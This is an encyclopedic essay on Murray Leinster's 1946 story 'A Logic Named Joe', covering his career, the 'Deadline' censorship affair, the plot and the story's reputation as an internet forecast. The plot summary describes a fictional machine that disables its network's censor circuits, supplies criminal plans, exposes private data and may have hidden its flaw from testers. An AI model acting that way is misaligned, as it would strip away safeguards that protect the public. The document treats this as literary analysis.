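# Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) and the networked computer that answers every question

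## Murray Leinster, the first computers and the machine stories of Astounding

"A Logic Named Joe" is a comic science fiction story by the American writer Murray Leinster, published under his real name, Will F. Jenkins, in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. In the story, a faulty home computer, which Leinster calls a "logic", switches off the restrictions on a national information network, which then tells anyone how to do whatever they ask about, including murder and robbery. Readers later admired the story as a forecast of the internet, and more recently some have taken it as a warning about AI. Leinster could have known little about computers when he wrote it, which affects how much credit it deserves on either count.

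### Leinster's working life

William Fitzgerald Jenkins (1896–1975) came from Norfolk, Virginia, and had no schooling past the eighth grade. Brown (2018), in *Trailblazing through Time and Space*, attributes this to his family's money troubles and adds that he had wanted to study chemistry. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Will F. Jenkins (1896–1975)*, he started as an office boy at Prudential, the insurance firm in Newark, New Jersey, became a bookkeeper there, and quit in 1917 to write full time. He lived by writing from then on, except during the two world wars, and later joked that he "only starved twice". He sold to the pulps, the cheap fiction magazines, in nearly every genre, including westerns, mysteries, jungle adventures, and love stories under the name Louisa Carter Lee. His first science fiction story, "The Runaway Skyscraper", about a building that falls backwards through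 time, appeared in the pulp *Argosy* in February 1919.

Reference works disagree about when Leinster started publishing, mostly because they count different things. Encyclopedia Virginia begins in 1913, with some epigrams for the literary magazine *The Smart Set* and a newspaper tribute to Robert E. Lee, for which a Confederate veteran sent him five dollars. The earliest magazine piece it can identify as his is a sketch from October 1915. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Leinster, Murray* has him publishing fiction from 1916, which fits a short story called "The Anti-Climax" in the July 1916 issue of *The Smart Set*. The 1918 date probably comes from lists like Telltale Books' *Murray Leinster*, which opens with a story of 26 January 1918 and leaves out the *Smart Set* work. His first short story should therefore be dated to 1916, not 1918.

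The size of his output is harder to establish. Encyclopedia Virginia gives about 1,800 stories in more than 150 periodicals. Another common figure, 1,500 or more, includes articles, so its count of stories alone would be lower. Brown says only "well over a thousand shorter works". An exact count may be impossible because some of Leinster's earliest magazine work appeared under a house name he shared with the critic H. L. Mencken.

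Leinster published nearly all his science fiction for the genre magazines under that name. He usually kept "Will F. Jenkins" for work aimed at general readers, including science fiction he sold to magazines like *The Saturday Evening Post*. "A Logic Named Joe" was an exception, appearing in *Astounding* under the Jenkins name because the same issue carried "Adapter", a space story by Leinster. He used one of his other names when an issue already had a Leinster piece, so the Jenkins byline is not a sign that the story was especially serious.

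By 1946 Leinster was one of the senior writers in the field and, unusually, also near his best. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places his finest short stories in the decade after the war, when most of his competitors had started writing twenty years after him. "First Contact", about two spaceship crews who each fear letting the other go home, had appeared in *Astounding* in May 1945. Fans called him the "Dean of Science Fiction", though several writers had that title, according to Fancyclopedia's *Murray Leinster*.

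During the Second World War, Leinster worked for the Office of War Information, the American government's propaganda agency. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) records that the government refused him a security clearance and that he left. Investigators had already looked into him once, because his 1942 *Astounding* story "Four Little Ships" seemed to them to describe secret submarine technology.

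Leinster was also an inventor, with a laboratory at home. In March 1952 he applied for a patent on his best-known invention, a way to film actors in front of projected scenery. *Apparatus for production of light effects in composite photography*, on Google Patents, describes a projector off to one side that throws a picture onto a slanted sheet of glass in front of the camera. The glass reflects part of the light onto a screen behind the actors. Tiny glass beads on the screen, more than 10,000 to the square inch, send the light back the way it came, so the camera, filming through the glass, records a bright background. The same picture also falls on the actors, but their skin and clothes scatter the light in all directions, and the picture on them is too faint to notice.

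Leinster's contribution was the arrangement of the parts, and his application credits earlier patents for the beaded screen. A second application, *Apparatus for the production of composite photographic effects* (Google Patents), followed in November 1953. It added more projectors and cameras so that a director could change the background while the actors kept going. The patent office issued both patents on 20 December 1955. Stanley Kubrick used front projection for the opening of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and that film made Hollywood take the technique seriously. Two Frenchmen had developed a very similar process at about the same time as Leinster, so it is a bit generous to call him "the inventor of front projection", as admirers sometimes do. But he did take existing parts and think hard about what people could do with them once they were connected, and the imaginary network of 1946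 comes from the same habit.

### What a reader could know of computers in March 1946

On 15 February 1946 American newspapers announced ENIAC, an electronic machine that the University of Pennsylvania had built for the army to calculate artillery firing tables. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, weighed some 30 tons, and could do 5,000 additions in a second. To give it a new problem, its operators had to reset switches and replug cables by hand. If the March 1946 issue of *Astounding*, which carried Leinster's story, went on sale in February, as the March 1944 issue had, the story and the news of ENIAC reached the public within weeks of each other. Leinster must have written the story before the announcement.

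Leinster could not have drawn on Colossus either, because the British government kept it secret until the 1970s. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park had used this electronic machine against German teleprinter ciphers since early 1944.

In 1946 a "computer" was usually a person, very often a woman, whose job was to do calculations with a desk machine. The University of Pennsylvania employed dozens of them to calculate firing tables, and six became ENIAC's first programmers. So a writer who wanted a name for a thinking appliance in the living room had good reason to make one up.

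The public did know about relays, which are electrically operated switches. Telephone exchanges and the first large automatic calculators ran on them. In August 1944, Harvard University and IBM had unveiled one of these calculators, the Mark I, which was about fifty feet long and did three additions a second. Leinster's logics and the "tanks" that serve them also run on relays. The Computer History Museum's account of the story notes that relays would have been far too slow and bulky for what he has them do. It also describes relays as the fastest devices of the time. That is wrong, since ENIAC's tubes were at least a thousand times faster, but it is a fair picture of what an outsider would have believed in 1945.

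A less famous machine comes closer to Leinster's idea. In September 1940 George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, let mathematicians at a meeting in New Hampshire type problems into a teleprinter. A relay calculator in New York worked out the answers and sent them back down the line. The system had only one terminal and one distant machine, with no stored information to look up, but it did take a question over a wire and return an answer. It is unclear whether Leinster knew about it. The Computer History Museum thinks he probably had little first-hand knowledge of computing and may have picked up press reports about the engineer Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 had described a desk that would hold a person's whole library on microfilm. Leinster could also have heard about the calculator from a Bell Laboratories engineer named Edgar Norton. *Beyond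 "Deadline"* mentions that the two had lunch with Leinster's editor in early 1944, but nobody recorded whether they talked about switches.

### Campbell's magazine and its machines

The editor at that lunch was John W. Campbell, who had taken over *Astounding* in the late 1930s while still in his twenties. Campbell had studied at MIT and made his name with adventures that spanned the universe, but as an editor he wanted stories about technology that might really arrive and what it would do to average people. He often gave writers their plots. A comic story about a household appliance that goes wrong suited him very well.

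The story also suited its moment, because by March 1946 readers had been told for seven months that this kind of fiction came true. Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, describes how the atomic bomb raised the standing of pulp science fiction almost immediately. The public began to treat its writers as prophets who had been proved right, some of them went on to advise government and university seminars, and even those who stayed with the magazines made more money.

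Four other stories from Campbell's *Astounding* are useful to compare with Leinster's because the danger comes from a different source in each. Two of them came out in 1947, after his, so they can't have influenced him, but they give a sense of what people worried about at the time.

Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (March 1942) is the first story to state the Three Laws of Robotics in full. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov credited Campbell with formulating the laws in a conversation in December 1940, and Campbell answered that he had only picked them out of what Asimov was already writing. In the fiction, the manufacturer builds the laws into every robot's brain, where no user can get at them.

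The trouble in Asimov's "Runaround" comes from a conflict between two of the laws that govern robots. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their station from overheating. They give the order casually, so it has only a weak hold on him. Speedy is an expensive model, so his makers have strengthened his sense of self-preservation, and something near the selenium pool could destroy him. The strength of the order stays constant, but his drive to protect himself grows as he gets closer to the danger. He gets stuck at the distance where the two are equal, running in circles and babbling as if drunk. More danger from the pool would only make the circle wider. One of the men finally walks out into the lethal heat where Speedy can see him. The First Law outweighs the others, so Speedy rescues him, which ends the deadlock. The laws that caused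 the problem also solve it, and Asimov never doubts that the First Law will hold.

In "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947) he had the manufacturer weaken that rule. Scientists at a research station in space must work briefly in weak gamma radiation. Their robots keep rushing in to save them from a negligible risk, and the radiation ruins the robots. So the manufacturer quietly supplies a few robots with only half the First Law. These may not injure a human being, but they may stand by while one comes to harm. When an irritated physicist tells one of them to get lost, it takes this as an order and hides among sixty-two identical-looking robots.

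The First Law had been in the way of the work, so people with a deadline weakened it without telling Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, who would have objected. She is appalled when she finds out. A robot with the shortened law, she argues, could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time, so letting go would not count as injury. But once the weight was falling, nothing would oblige the robot to catch it. A robot could therefore kill someone in two permitted steps. Calvin traps the robot because it has learned to tell deadly rays from harmless ones and can't resist acting on the knowledge. It comes at her before the staff destroy it.

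In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (July 1947), nobody weakens the machines' rules. Sleek black machines called humanoids arrive in an American town under a Prime Directive to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. They follow it faithfully. They take over the driving and the cooking, and they lock away kitchen knives and tools because people cut themselves. They operate on the brains of people who are unhappy about this to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them because his own discoveries had fed a terrible war on his home planet and he no longer trusted human beings with power. A central installation on that planet directs every unit, and Sledge protected it against tampering by anyone, including himself. When he realizes what he has done, he tries to destroy it from a distance and fails, and the humanoids operate on him too. The protection he built against misuse works,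 but it also prevents him from correcting his mistake. The story is the bleakest of the four, and it holds up disturbingly well.

Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline" (March 1944) has a thin plot and no thinking machine. An agent of the Seilla lands behind the lines of the Sixa ("Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards) to destroy their atomic bomb. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Cartmill, Cleve*, the Seilla could use such a weapon but decline to because they fear what it would do. Readers remember the story for its pages of technical talk about separating uranium-235 and setting off a bomb, published seventeen months before Hiroshima.

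Most of that talk came from Campbell. In August 1943 he wrote to Cartmill that it was "fact, not theory" that researchers had already separated uranium by the pound, which was not yet true, and he went on to explain bomb design by letter. Cartmill admitted taking "the major portion" of the technical material straight from Campbell's letters, according to Berger's later study of the investigation, as quoted in an account by the Lyncean Group, a discussion club. Two months before Campbell's letter, the Office of Censorship, which relied on editors to cooperate, had asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic fission or uranium, but it had not considered fiction.

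Arthur Riley, an officer of the army's Counter-Intelligence Corps, visited Campbell's office on 8 March 1944. Campbell lectured him on the long public history of atomic energy. Riley then separately questioned the two men from the lunch, Norton and Leinster. Norton thought the story "childish". Leinster called it "pretty good" and "quite accurate", which was brave because the government had already refused him a clearance. Both assured Riley that everything in it was public knowledge. On the West Coast, an agent had Cartmill's postman sound him out about the story.

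In the usual version, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction repeats, Campbell truthfully persuaded the authorities that the material was available in any public library. In April 1946, a month after Leinster's story appeared, the fan magazine *Scientifictionist* reported that Campbell had convinced the army that the enemy would notice if atomic stories vanished from *Astounding*. The New York Review of Science Fiction describes a less flattering outcome. Lieutenant Colonel W. B. Parsons, a security officer at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consulted his own experts and accepted that the separate facts might well be public, but he objected that Cartmill had put them together in one convenient place. Campbell got a stern letter telling him to comply, backed by the government's power to bar the magazine from the mails. The article says that no more atomic war stories appeared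 for a year. This slightly overstates the case, since *Astounding* printed Lewis Padgett's "The Piper's Son" in February 1945, although that story is set in a world remade by atomic war and doesn't explain how to build a weapon.

I think most readers would now agree that Parsons had the stronger argument, although no one has found that the story did any damage. Finding and combining facts scattered across a library takes time and skill, and a text that collects and orders them saves the reader some of both. This applies even more to a machine that assembles the answer for each person who asks. Leinster had been questioned about this issue, and within two years he wrote about a network that blocks certain questions until a faulty logic removes the block. The interview may have given him the idea, but that is a guess. He was quick to use the bomb in his fiction. *The Murder of the U.S.A.*,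 a novel about a nuclear attack by an unknown country, also came out in 1946, and he liked to say that the enemy might have won the war by reading science fiction magazines.

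## How Joe removes the restrictions and how he is stopped

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) is narrated by a repairman at the Logics Company, a married man with children who is looking forward to his pension. He talks in slang and pieced together much of the story afterwards. He also guesses freely about things he didn't see, so almost everything the reader learns about Joe's state of mind is his guess.

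### The logic, the tank and the censor block

A logic looks like a television set with keys instead of dials. The user types the name of a station to watch its program, or a friend's name to make a video call. If he asks about the weather, a horse race or a share price, the answer appears on the screen. A logic also does sums, keeps accounts, and gives advice on anything from chemistry to love.

The company created this product partly by accident. A man named Carson had invented a circuit that could select any of a practically unlimited number of other circuits. The company connected it to a calculating service it ran for businesses, added a screen for speed, and was surprised by the result. According to the narrator, it is still finding out what logics can do.

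The information is in the tank, a large building full of facts and recorded broadcasts, which is linked to similar tanks all over the country. Technicians put the facts on data plates. When someone types a request, the logic closes relays in the tank to connect to whatever the request requires. Only logics close the relays, and they are supposed to do so only when a user wants something.

A censor block stops certain questions, and the screen shows the notice "Public Policy Forbids This Service." The narrator's first reason for the blocks is that children would ask about things they are too young for, and he hints at other reasons. Leinster doesn't say where the censor circuits are, but they are presumably in the same building as the relays, because when they fail the narrator calls the tank and tells the staff to check theirs. If so, the design has a serious weakness, because every household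 has an appliance that can operate switches in the building that holds the restrictions. A logic also apparently has no rules about harm, unlike Asimov's robots, whose manufacturer built rules into each one's brain.

### From a factory flaw to a service on every screen

Joe comes off the assembly line on 3 August with a flaw too small for the factory's precision gauges to measure. It makes him, in the narrator's words, "a individual", but he still passes the regular tests. The narrator suggests that Joe either didn't yet know he was different or realized that the company would scrap him if he showed it. The second explanation would mean that Joe was deceiving people from the start, but the narrator is only speculating.

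The Korlanovitch family gets Joe late on a Saturday night. At noon on Sunday they go for a drive and leave him switched on, and by two o'clock he has changed how every logic in town works. The narrator supposes that Joe spent those two hours exploring the tank by remote control and discovered that logics could do much that nobody had thought to ask of them.

Joe "wants to work right", and the narrator insists that he isn't vicious and has nothing in common with the robots in other stories that decide to replace the human race. For a machine that answers questions, working right means answering them well. That is an ordinary aim for a good appliance, but Joe has much more initiative than an appliance should, and he also wants to get people to ask for things they haven't thought of.

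Joe closes relays in the tank in a pattern that lets the other logics combine facts from many data plates into a plan of action. He blocks the censor circuits because they interfere with the service he thinks logics ought to give humanity. He then has each logic announce a "new and improved logics service" before it does what its user wants, and invite anyone who doesn't know how to do something to ask. The announcement calls the old service, which supplied information, "consultive" and the new one, which also gives instructions, "directive."

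The maintenance men are playing cards when one of them calls his wife and sees the announcement. His first worry is that customers will complain when they ask how to get rid of their wives and the censor circuits stop them. As a joke, he types in that question. The screen asks whether his wife is blonde or brunette, and he answers "blonde". It then names an ingredient of green shoe polish that kills only blond women, tells him to color some pea soup with it, and assures him that no court can convict him.

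Leinster invented the chemical, but he explains how the logic knows about it. According to the on-screen message, the fact did not come from any human experiment and is "a product of logics service". No one had put this poison on a data plate for the censors to guard. The logic worked it out from other facts, which may each have been harmless. The men believe the answer immediately, because a logic can no more make a mistake than any other calculating machine. Leinster never shows anyone trying the soup, but the service's other instructions work when his characters follow them.

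### What people ask for

Many of the answers are useful. One person learns a new way to serve leftover soup. A drunk asks how to keep his wife from finding out that he has been drinking, and learns that a certain brand of hair shampoo contains a detergent that neutralizes alcohol. He takes a dose and is sober in five minutes, and he later patents the remedy and gets rich. An industrial researcher asks how to make a vacuum tube that needs no heated filament, and gets the answer from the logic after his colleagues have worked on the problem for thirty years.

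The same service also helps people commit crimes. A boy of fourteen whose father won't give him money asks how to make a lot of it fast, and gets the best counterfeiting device yet known. The police catch him three days later, after he has spent two thousand credits, and can tell his notes from real ones only because he tinkered with the printer. A bank president jokingly asks how to rob his own bank, reads a short and excellent plan, and shouts for the police. Over the next twenty-four hours there are fifty-four more robberies than usual, some of which nobody ever solves. The police keep finding improved burglars' tools for a couple of years afterwards, long after Joe is out of action.

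Some users cause trouble without meaning to. A child asks how to find buried treasure, and the logic tells him how to build a machine that seems to reach around through extra dimensions. He is happily carrying home a bank's gold reserve when the bank notices. The service answers his question as he typed it and does not check whether the gold belongs to anyone. A filter that looked only for malicious questions would probably have let this one through.

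The Korlanovitches come home at seven on Sunday evening, and the father turns Joe off because he has had enough excitement for one day. The pattern of relays collapses at once, and the announcements disappear from every screen. The children turn Joe on again on Monday morning. By then, anyone who asks for the news gets a full account of what the service did on Sunday, which makes people more eager to try it.

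The worst invasion of privacy starts when Laurine, an old girlfriend of the narrator, comes to town and tries to find him. She has had four husbands and shot one of them, and a court acquitted her. From her hotel room she asks the service, "How can I find Ducky?", using her old name for him. Joe can't answer. The narrator is a maintenance man, so his logic is unlisted, and the tank keeps no data plates on unlisted logics because people change their codes so often.

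Joe collects the missing information himself. He tells Laurine to leave her logic on and wait for a call. Logics then start asking people their names before connecting them, supposedly to demonstrate a new secretarial service. When the narrator types his own name, out of what he calls "morbid curiosity", the screen asks whether anyone ever called him Ducky. He says yes, and the screen shows him Laurine's bedroom.

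Meanwhile, the demonstration has exposed everyone else's private information. The narrator's wife, trying to call the butcher, sees her age, her debts at every store, her husband's wages and three arrests, and a reminder that she once left him for three weeks. He assures her that the tank must be giving such details only to the household they concern, but she has already looked up the neighbors. She has learned that the woman next door is forty-two, not thirty, and that another neighbor has had her husband arrested five times. She demands that he stop the service before anyone types her name, then hangs up to look up the woman across the street while she still can.

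The science fiction writer Barry Malzberg calls the story "bitterly funny" in *The Dean of Gloucester, Virginia*, his introduction to a collection of Leinster's fiction. This scene is a good example, because she is right to be horrified but can't stop looking.

The most dangerous questions come from people who want to improve the world. One man asks how to bring in his own social system at once and gets an answer, but he doesn't ask whether the system would work. A retired preacher of seventy asks how to cure the human race of sexual desire and learns he would need to build a kind of broadcasting station. His plan comes to light only because he tries to raise money for it instead of asking the service how to pay for it. Another group wants everyone to leave the cities and live in the woods, and has nearly got its instructions. A gang who consider themselves "Superior Men" are quietly asking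 what weapons would let them take over.

These cases are worse than the robberies, which harm a bank and its customers, because one successful user could change everybody's life. The preacher's transmitter, for example, would have worked on the whole species. Leinster leaves all of these plans unfinished, which keeps the story comic. They fail mostly because of luck or lack of funds.

### Why the technicians can't turn it off

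When the narrator finally reaches the tank, the technician who answers is exhausted. His team has just managed to clamp off the data plates on high explosives, and requests for help with counterfeiting are increasing by the minute. The team is also trying to shut off by force the relays to any plates that might help with murder. It still has to deal with the circuits that are moving money from bank to bank for people who asked how to get rich quickly. The technician considers the exposure of everyone's private life "a very light matter" and hopes it will keep people busy.

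The technicians are trying to block each dangerous subject separately. This can work for explosives, if the dangerous facts are on a few plates. It can't work for the poisoned soup, because the logic made that answer from facts that would have been filed under other subjects. To prevent such answers, the technicians would have to block much of chemistry and medicine, which would make the network much less useful. They also don't know what is causing the trouble, so Joe can keep offering new services while they block the old ones.

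The narrator tells the technician to shut down the tank. The technician replies that it has done the computing for every business office for years. It also distributes ninety-four percent of all broadcasts, carries all calls, and records every business agreement. "Logics *are* civilization," he says, and without them people would have to go back to a way of living they have forgotten how to run. The narrator realizes this is true and compares it to cave dwellers having to give up fire. Logics have replaced typewriters, telephones, newspapers, reference libraries, filing clerks, and consulting lawyers and doctors, and apparently nobody has kept the old systems running as a backup.

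The argument is strong against a permanent shutdown but weaker against a short one. A few hours without broadcasts would surely have done less harm than letting the Superior Men finish their questions. But a short shutdown would have helped only if the technicians had used it to find the cause. If they had restarted the tank with Joe still plugged in at the Korlanovitches', he could presumably have closed the same relays again.

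They needed to disconnect one household machine. The whole service had stopped on Sunday evening and started again the next morning, as if someone had flipped a switch, but no one in the story remarks on this clue.

### The question at the pay-logic

The narrator isn't looking for the cause either when he works it out. He has fled his office because Laurine wants to marry him and has offered to discuss it with his wife. He is driving around in a company car with a spare logic in the back, complaining to himself that people had been playing happily like children until "a guy named Joe" came along and squashed their mud pies. The phrase leads him to the answer, and he later names the machine Joe. He reasons that a logic must have started the relays closing, because nothing in the tank can, and that the logic must also have designed the pattern, because it is too complicated for a human to have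 done so.

He goes into a restaurant and puts a coin in a public logic. He asks whether someone could modify a logic to help with long-term planning that is beyond human brains, and the answer is "Definitely yes." He asks how large the changes would have to be and learns that they are microscopic, too small for modern gauges to check. He also learns that they can come about only by an extremely improbable accident, which has happened once. Then he asks how to get the result of that accident for this "highly necessary work", and the screen shows the Korlanovitches' address.

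He sweats as he types, afraid that whatever is behind the service will become suspicious. He is relying on the rule that logics can't lie. A logic might still refuse to answer, but refusing was the censor circuits' job, and Joe has blocked them. Leinster doesn't point this out, but in a network that will tell anybody anything, Joe's address is as easy to get as anyone else's.

The scene also suggests that Joe did not deliberately hide his difference at the factory. A machine that had deceived the inspectors to save itself would have had good reason to be careful here, yet Joe gives a stranger his address after three questions. The flattering wording may have fooled him, since the narrator seems to be offering the kind of work he wants. The simpler explanation is that Joe cares about giving good answers and hardly at all about his own survival, and that he passed the factory tests because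 they couldn't detect what was wrong with him.

The Korlanovitch children have asked to see real cannibals, and their logic is showing them a film of a fertility dance that the censors normally reserve for anthropology professors and postgraduate medical students. The narrator tells them that the logic is about to break down and connects the spare. He disconnects Joe, calls his office on the new machine, and gets through without any announcement. The technicians could have asked a logic the same questions at any time since Sunday afternoon.

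### Joe in the cellar

The narrator tells the company that he fell downstairs with the old logic and smashed it. He has to pay for it, but he considers that cheap because the company would salvage the parts if he returned it, and the faulty one might end up in another machine. He puts Joe in his own cellar and tells nobody what happened. The company still doesn't know that such a flaw is possible, and its gauges still can't find it, so the only protection against a second Joe is that the accident is very unlikely.

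The narrator doesn't destroy Joe. Sometimes he thinks about taking an ax to Joe and sometimes about turning him on. He could use a couple of million dollars, and if he gets tired of being old, he could connect Joe just long enough to ask how an old man can stop being old. He adds that this "couldn't be allowed out general, of course", because there has to be room for children to grow up. The story breaks off in the middle of his next thought, on the word "maybe".

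Leinster's own explanation, in a 1951 summary, was that the machine lacked "discrimination", the ability to tell which requests it ought to carry out. That fits most of the story very well. Joe plans robberies and dinners with what the narrator calls "a fine impartiality", and the narrator wishes that someone could tame Joe and get him to work "just reasonable". Leinster returned to thinking machines in a 1954 essay, "To Build a Robot Brain", which his daughters Billee Stallings and Jo-an Evans reprinted alongside the story in their 2011 biography of him.

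The story also works as a fable of temptation, which shifts attention from the machine to the people using it. By the end, the narrator knows better than anyone what Joe can do, and he is still tempted. He is in the same position on the opening page, when he has Joe in the cellar and might still destroy him with an ax, so he tells the whole story while making up his mind. Even the subplot fits, because Laurine attracts and terrifies him in much the same way, although he runs from her and keeps Joe in the house.

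Temptation explains less of the middle of the story. The bank president was joking, the child with the gold thought he had found treasure, and the preacher wanted nothing for himself. The technicians leave the tank running out of fear of what would happen without it, not temptation. The Computer History Museum describes that part of the story better when it writes of our dependence on our tools and the fear of losing control of them. Leinster's "discrimination" is also still needed to explain why a bad or merely careless wish gets a working plan.

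The temptation reading is right about the narrator but too narrow to explain the town. It does show why his solution is uncomfortable, because with Joe in the cellar, he alone decides which questions the machine may answer, and he is already considering an exception for himself.

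## The story as a forecast of home computers and the internet

"A Logic Named Joe" was popular with its first readers. Campbell regularly tallied how readers ranked the stories in each issue, and in June 1946 he reported that this one had come first for March, ahead of another Leinster story, "Adapter". It became famous as a prediction more than thirty years later, after people had started buying computers for their homes.

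### From the magazine to the radio

In 1950 Shasta, a small science fiction publisher, included the story in *Sidewise in Time*, a collection of six Leinster stories with a first edition of 5,000 copies. The book database Author Wars also lists an Australian edition, a 36-page booklet that sold for ninepence.

Radio probably brought the story a much larger audience. NBC broadcast a half-hour version in its series *Dimension X* on 1 July 1950, though some sources wrongly say 1 June. Sherwood, in *Dimension X — "A Logic Named Joe"*, writes that the live performance started thirty seconds late because the newsroom was reporting that American troops had begun moving into Korea, and the Korean War did not start until 25 June. The series also began on Saturday 8 April, and this was the thirteenth episode, which matches the thirteenth Saturday, 1 July. Encyclopedia Virginia gives the same date.

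NBC used the script again on 28 December 1955 in *X Minus One*, a revival of the earlier series. The podcast note *X Minus One "A Logic Named Joe"* (2009) names Clarice A. Ross as the adaptor.

Sherwood finds the radio version fairly close to the original. The main difference is the ending. According to a post on the discussion site Scanalyst, the script shortens the story and replaces its ambiguous ending, which suggests that the danger isn't over, with "a nice, clean wrapping up".

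The radio version is set in 1974, according to the blog post *Friday's Favorite OTR* (2014). That date was a very good guess for the arrival of home computers. In 1974 Intel introduced the 8080, the microprocessor that launched the first generation of personal computers. The Altair 8800, a computer built around it, followed in January 1975. The internet took about twenty years longer to reach ordinary homes.

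### How the story became famous as a prophecy

Isaac Asimov did a lot to establish the story's reputation. In 1982 he and Martin H. Greenberg reprinted it in an anthology of the best science fiction of 1946. In his introduction, Asimov called it "prophetic" and one of Leinster's finest stories. He thought it was accurate if the reader changed "logics" to "home computers" and made a few other "inconsequential semantic changes". In 1984 the story appeared, with notes by Asimov, in *Machines That Think*, an anthology of stories about robots and computers.

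Asimov's praise was too generous for 1982. People used their home computers mostly for games, typing and simple programs. Few owners could connect to a remote database, and none could type in an ordinary question on any subject and expect a sensible answer. Changing a few words doesn't remove those differences. In effect, Asimov was praising Leinster for predicting the home computer. The network became the main attraction only after the World Wide Web spread in the 1990s.

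Robert Wilfred Franson (2001) reviewed the story because he had several times read that science fiction failed to predict the personal computer or the Web. The Scanalyst post and Gizmodo's *The 1946 Story That Predicted How Crazy the Internet Could Get* (io9, 2016) start from the same complaint. Writers who want a counterexample have a reason to count predictions generously. Franson lists twenty-one features of modern computing that he finds in the story, from keyboards to coin-operated internet access in restaurants. One is "central software upload", his name for what Joe does to the tank, although Leinster describes only relays and the word "software" did not yet exist.

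Others called the forecast accurate without arguing the case. In 2007 the critic Dave Truesdale called the story "absolutely incredible" and its picture of the home computer and the internet "righteously dead on". Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2014) introduces an excerpt by stating that Leinster "predicted the Internet in 1946".

Eric Swedin and David Ferro, who had written a history of computers together, examined the story more carefully in two 2011 essays. *Murray Leinster and "A Logic Named Joe"* appeared in a book on science fiction and computing. *Rebooting "A Logic Named Joe"*, on the influences behind the story, appeared in a collection about how well science fiction predicts the future. The Computer History Museum later called the story one of the most prescient in science fiction, but pointed out several things Leinster got wrong.

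Gizmodo's piece referred readers to a longer article by Shaun Nichols in *The Register*, a technology news site. Nichols stressed that the story appeared in 1946, only ten years after the BBC started regular television and twenty-three years before the Arpanet, the research network that grew into the internet. He added that Steve Jobs of Apple got credit for seeing a market for home computers in the late 1970s, but Leinster had predicted it nearly a decade before Jobs was born. The comparison is a bit unfair to Jobs because he had to sell people a working machine.

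### What Leinster got right and wrong

| In the story | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every home has a machine with a screen and keys | Personal computers arrived in the 1970s, and many homes had one by 1995 | Match |
| Linked tanks across the country store information for everyone | The Arpanet began in 1969 and the Web in the early 1990s | Match |
| People ask questions in plain language | Early search engines mostly matched words; chatbots made full questions and answers routine in the 2020s | Match, but very late |
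| Households make video calls | These became common in the 2000s | Match |
| Strangers can look up a person's debts, wages and arrests | Companies and governments keep such records in databases, and some become public or leak | Match |
| Logics help with homework | Computers do this every day | Match |
| Relays do the switching | Computers use transistors on microchips | Miss |
| Only technicians put facts in the tanks | Anyone can publish online | Miss |
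| Logics never make mistakes | Programs have bugs, and many web pages are wrong | Miss |
| Someone away from home uses a coin-operated logic | Most people carry a connected computer in their pocket | Miss |

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Internet* (updated September 2025) also lists plane schedules, online shopping, and the recording of video calls among the story's parallels with today's internet.

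Relays are Leinster's least important mistake, since the plot would be the same with any other switch. His omission of publishing by users matters much more, because it makes his network a different kind of thing from the internet. People in the story can call each other and file business agreements, but they can't post anything for strangers to read. There are no blogs, forums or social media, and nobody spreads rumors through the tank or puts up fake pages.

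Everyone in the story trusts the machines, partly because technicians chose which facts to include. When the narrator's wife looks up her neighbor's age, she has good reason to believe the answer, whereas someone who finds an age on a website has to wonder who wrote the page. Leinster foresaw trouble over privacy and dangerous knowledge, but he did not foresee false information, which has been one of the internet's worst problems.

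The Computer History Museum counts central control as another difference, contrasting the tank with the Arpanet, which had many connected computers and no single machine at the center. This overstates the difference, because Leinster's tanks are linked across the country. The museum is more convincing when it says that no single organization owns the internet or decides what everyone may see. Several countries block particular websites, though, much as the censor circuits block questions.

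The long list also makes the matches look more independent than they are. Once the Carson circuit can connect a household screen to practically anything, the screen can show a television program, a share price or a friend's face. Franson's twenty-one items therefore come down to a few large ideas: ordinary families own the machine, it does the work of several older devices, and most of the information is stored elsewhere. Leinster also foresaw that people would soon be unable to manage without it.

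Leinster's success may be partly luck. The pulps printed thousands of stories about future machines, and later readers remember the one that matches what was built. The museum uses the phrase "lucky guesses" and notes that few such writers were trying to predict anything. Leinster needed an appliance for a farce, which worked best if everyone owned one and it held all their personal information.

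Leinster's understanding of how people would behave is harder to attribute to luck. Mark Bernstein (2010), a specialist in hypertext (text with links to other texts), pointed out that children in the story soon ask their logics about sex, that adults ask about fraud, and that the children's questions horrify the adults. He also noticed that fixing computers is a bad job in the story, and that people replace faulty machines that they could repair. Leinster could have learned most of this by watching people use telephones and radios, without knowing any electronics, and it has proved more accurate than his engineering.

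Steven H Silver, reviewing a 2005 collection of Leinster's fiction, doubted that the story would be considered important if the internet didn't exist. He thought readers would then find it enjoyable but dated, because it belongs to a world before women sought political and economic equality. He is probably right about its importance. Readers enjoyed the story enough to rank it first in the 1946 poll without knowing that any of it would come true, but they lived in the society that now looks dated. Modern readers have to put up with a wife who mainly gossips and an ex-girlfriend who mainly chases the narrator, and they would have less reason to do so if the logics had been as poor a forecast as most imaginary machines.

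### Earlier networks and libraries

Several writers had described parts of Leinster's system before him. Mark Twain's "From the 'London Times' of 1904" (1898) features a "telelectroscope" that connects to telephone systems all over the world. Anyone can use it to watch distant events and discuss them with people any distance away. This is very close to live video, but it has no store of information to search.

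E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is closer still. Its characters live alone in small rooms and see each other only through the Machine, which also feeds them and puts them to bed. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, calls it "uncannily prescient". The main character, Vashti, consults a manual called the Book of the Machine to find out which button to press when she is cold, ill or stuck for a word. When she mentions during a video call that she feels unwell, medical equipment drops from the ceiling to treat her.

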